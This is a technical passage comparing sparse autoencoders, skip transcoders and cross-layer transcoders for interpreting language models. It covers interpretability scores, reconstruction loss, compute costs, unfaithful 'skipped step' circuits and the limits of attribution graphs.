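Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe about 500 latents from each dictionary and then use the descriptions to predict where the latents were active. The scores below are from the "fuzzing" version of this test, in which the model judges whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activated the latent. All the dictionaries in the table have 32 active latents per token.

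| Model | Score, autoencoder | Score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. Ordinary transcoders, which the researchers tested only on Pythia 160M, were nearly as interpretable as skip transcoders but raised the loss more than the autoencoder did (1.23% versus 1.10%). The better reconstruction therefore comes from the skip path.

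The title is broader than the experiment, which trained all its autoencoders on MLP outputs and none on the residual stream. The gap in scores may also partly reflect the site, because a transcoder's latents are computed from the MLP's input and these autoencoders' latents from its output. Dunefsky and colleagues found a small gap when both kinds of dictionary used the MLP's input, but their sample was also small.

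Paulo and colleagues suggest that anyone planning more than one dictionary for a model should train transcoders on the MLPs instead of autoencoders on the residual stream. They reason that autoencoders at neighbouring points in the stream learn very similar features, while those on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones, a claim they take from earlier work and did not measure. The advice does not apply to the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, because Templeton and colleagues put all their compute into one site.

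They add that a skip transcoder can easily be turned into a "residual stream transcoder". The stream after the MLP is $\tilde{x} + m$, so adding the identity matrix to $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ makes the transcoder predict the stream itself. The prediction would be accurate, but the latents would still describe only what this MLP adds. Everything earlier layers wrote would pass through the skip path without any latent to represent it.

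### Latents that write to every later MLP

Chaining one transcoder per layer produces long explanations. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the explanation contained a path of seven latents, all for Copenhagen.

Such chains arise because, in many models, the residual stream vector grows longer with depth and each layer divides its input by a measure of that length. If the vector doubles in length over ten layers, a feature written once at the start is half as strong in the tenth layer's normalized input. To keep the feature readable, the model has to amplify it repeatedly, and every layer that does so needs a latent for it.

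The cross-layer transcoder merges such a chain into one latent. Each latent belongs to a layer, reads the residual stream there, and has a separate decoder column for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the latents that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

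Training minimises the error on all the MLP outputs together, plus a sparsity penalty. Anthropic could therefore return to the MLPs and still handle cross-layer superposition, because a feature that several layers produce jointly needs only one latent.

Ameisen and colleagues trained these dictionaries on the 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
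|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest dictionary, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The Haiku dictionary has nearly as many latents as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, but its latents cover every MLP in the model instead of one point in the residual stream.

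The trained dictionary let the team replace all the MLPs at once. With the largest dictionary, the altered 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on half the test prompts. This test is harder than splicing in a dictionary at one site because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The team also made it harder by removing prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back, hold the attention patterns fixed, and draw a graph of how the active latents influence one another and the output.

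The clearest figures for the gain of cross-layer over per-layer transcoders come from two example prompts, with 10 million latents for each design. On the first prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer design and 3.7 with the per-layer one. On the second, the share of influence that ran from input to output entirely through latents, without passing through reconstruction error, was 0.61 for the cross-layer design and 0.37 for the per-layer one. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit, was nearly the same for both (0.80 against 0.78). Averages over 260 prompts also favoured the cross-layer design, and the team describes changing the design as a bigger improvement than adding latents.

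Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder column for its own layer and each later one. In a model with 26 layers, a latent has one encoder row and an average of 13.5 decoder columns, compared with one of each in an ordinary transcoder. Two million latents for Gemma 2 2B have about 67 billion parameters, more than 25 times as many as the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training them on a billion tokens takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that training 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens takes about 3,800 hours. With the same compute, they found cross-layer transcoders better than per-layer ones on some measures and comparable on others, because the cross-layer ones need far fewer latents.

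Replacing the MLPs doesn't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

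### Skipped steps

A dictionary that merges several layers into one latent may merge steps that the model takes in sequence. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this on a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced its deep circuit with a sum of shallow ones, and common sparsity penalties favoured this result.

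The chess example shows why. Suppose a first MLP computes $c$ ("this is a chess player") from $a$ and $b$, and a second MLP reads $c$ and writes $g$, a direction that makes the word "grandmaster" more likely. A faithful dictionary uses two latents, one for each step. But a single latent in the first layer can read $a$ and $b$ and write both $c$ and $g$, each to the right MLP output. Both versions reconstruct the outputs perfectly. If every decoder column has length one and every activation is 1, they compare as follows:

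| | Two latents, one per step | One latent for both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty on the joint length of a latent's decoder columns | 2 | 1.41 |
| Penalty on the sum of their lengths | 2 | 2 |

Ameisen and colleagues use the joint length inside a function that levels off for strong activations, so it comes closer to counting active latents. Either way, the shortcut gets a lower penalty. The sum of lengths, which Lindsey and colleagues chose for their crosscoders, removes the incentive to take the shortcut in this example, but it also removes the reward for merging latents when two MLPs really produce a feature together.

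The single latent would be the correct description if both MLPs worked directly from $a$ and $b$. Deleting $c$ between the layers tests this. If the model works in two steps, it stops writing $g$, whereas the one-latent dictionary predicts no change.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic warned in 2024 that the causal account from a cross-layer dictionary probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the Copenhagen prompt, where per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this.

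Their main reply is to test the graphs by intervention. When they removed individual latents on 20 prompts, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction, so they are not an obviously more faithful alternative.

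Evidence from large models is less clear than the toy example. The ICML paper reports that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, and because the model's true circuit is unknown, nobody can be sure which is right. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with the division of 360 active latents among 36 layers learned during training. An even division would give each layer 10. The third layer received 13.8, although its MLP output was easy to reconstruct, and the last received 0.9.

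Zhuo and colleagues attribute the extra latents in early layers to their ability to write to all later layers with little extra penalty. This fits the criticism, but a dictionary that correctly merged amplification chains would also favour early layers. The MLP outputs in layers 15 to 19, in the middle of the model, were the hardest to reconstruct, and a dictionary that divided its latents evenly among layers left more than 40% of their variance unexplained. Current transcoders therefore capture less of the computation in the middle layers than elsewhere.

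### Structure the model may not use

A broader criticism is that any dictionary trained on activations may learn structure that comes from the data and that the model does not use. Suppose the residual stream has perpendicular directions of length one for two languages, Finnish and Swedish, and two topics, sailing and cooking, and later layers read language and topic separately. A Finnish text about sailing activates the Finnish and sailing directions. A dictionary with a latent for each of the four features has a sparsity penalty of 2 on this text. A dictionary with a latent for each combination has a penalty of about 1.41, the length of the combined vector. Training therefore favours a latent for "sailing in Finnish", even though no part of the model treats that combination as a unit.

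Ten languages and ten topics make 100 combinations but only 20 separate features, so larger dictionaries have more room for latents that represent combinations instead of the separate features. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in their cross-layer transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Latents also became more specific as the dictionaries grew. The team grouped related latents by hand to deal with this, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

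This criticism applies most to residual stream autoencoders, because their training uses no information about what the model does with the vector. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, so representing distinctions that the MLP ignores doesn't help it. It still has to reproduce the whole output, including any part that no later layer reads.

One reply is that the wrong units may be good enough. Someone who wants to know whether the model represents sailing can add up the effects of all the latents that involve it. Another reply is that interventions can show whether a latent matters, as ablations on Claude 3 Sonnet did for the Kobe Bryant prompt. Neither reply helps much when the aim is to reconstruct the model's algorithm, because a circuit of combined latents has many more connections than the model's own circuit.

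### What researchers use, and for what

Work on circuits has largely moved to transcoders. In August 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint post on circuit tracing and cross-layer transcoders. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced the post along with open-source dictionaries and training code. Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, released the weights of their transcoders in November 2026. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1 and includes a version that accounts for how far image generation has progressed.

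The preference for middle layers has carried over to transcoders. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for a chess-playing transformer that covers only the fourth and fifth layers, partly to save compute and partly because those layers had the most interpretable representations in preliminary tests. The paper calls training dictionaries at medium depth "common practice".

Some researchers have gone back to neurons, as in the 2026 study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Ameisen and colleagues had also expected useful insights from neurons, though both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons in their tests.

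Autoencoders on the residual stream remain in use for other purposes. The 2026 dictionaries for Qwen3-8B and the largest single-layer dictionaries for Gemma 3 cover only the stream, and one dictionary there is still the least compute-intensive way to survey what a model represents at a given depth.

Removing a concept from a model also requires working in the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues could not apply standard tests of unlearning and concept erasure to their transcoders, because these tests need latents that contain all the information in the stream at a token. If a concept has a strength of 6 in the stream and one MLP wrote 4.5 of it, switching off that MLP's transcoder latent leaves 1.5 for later layers to read. A latent in a good stream dictionary represents the full 6, whichever layers wrote it.
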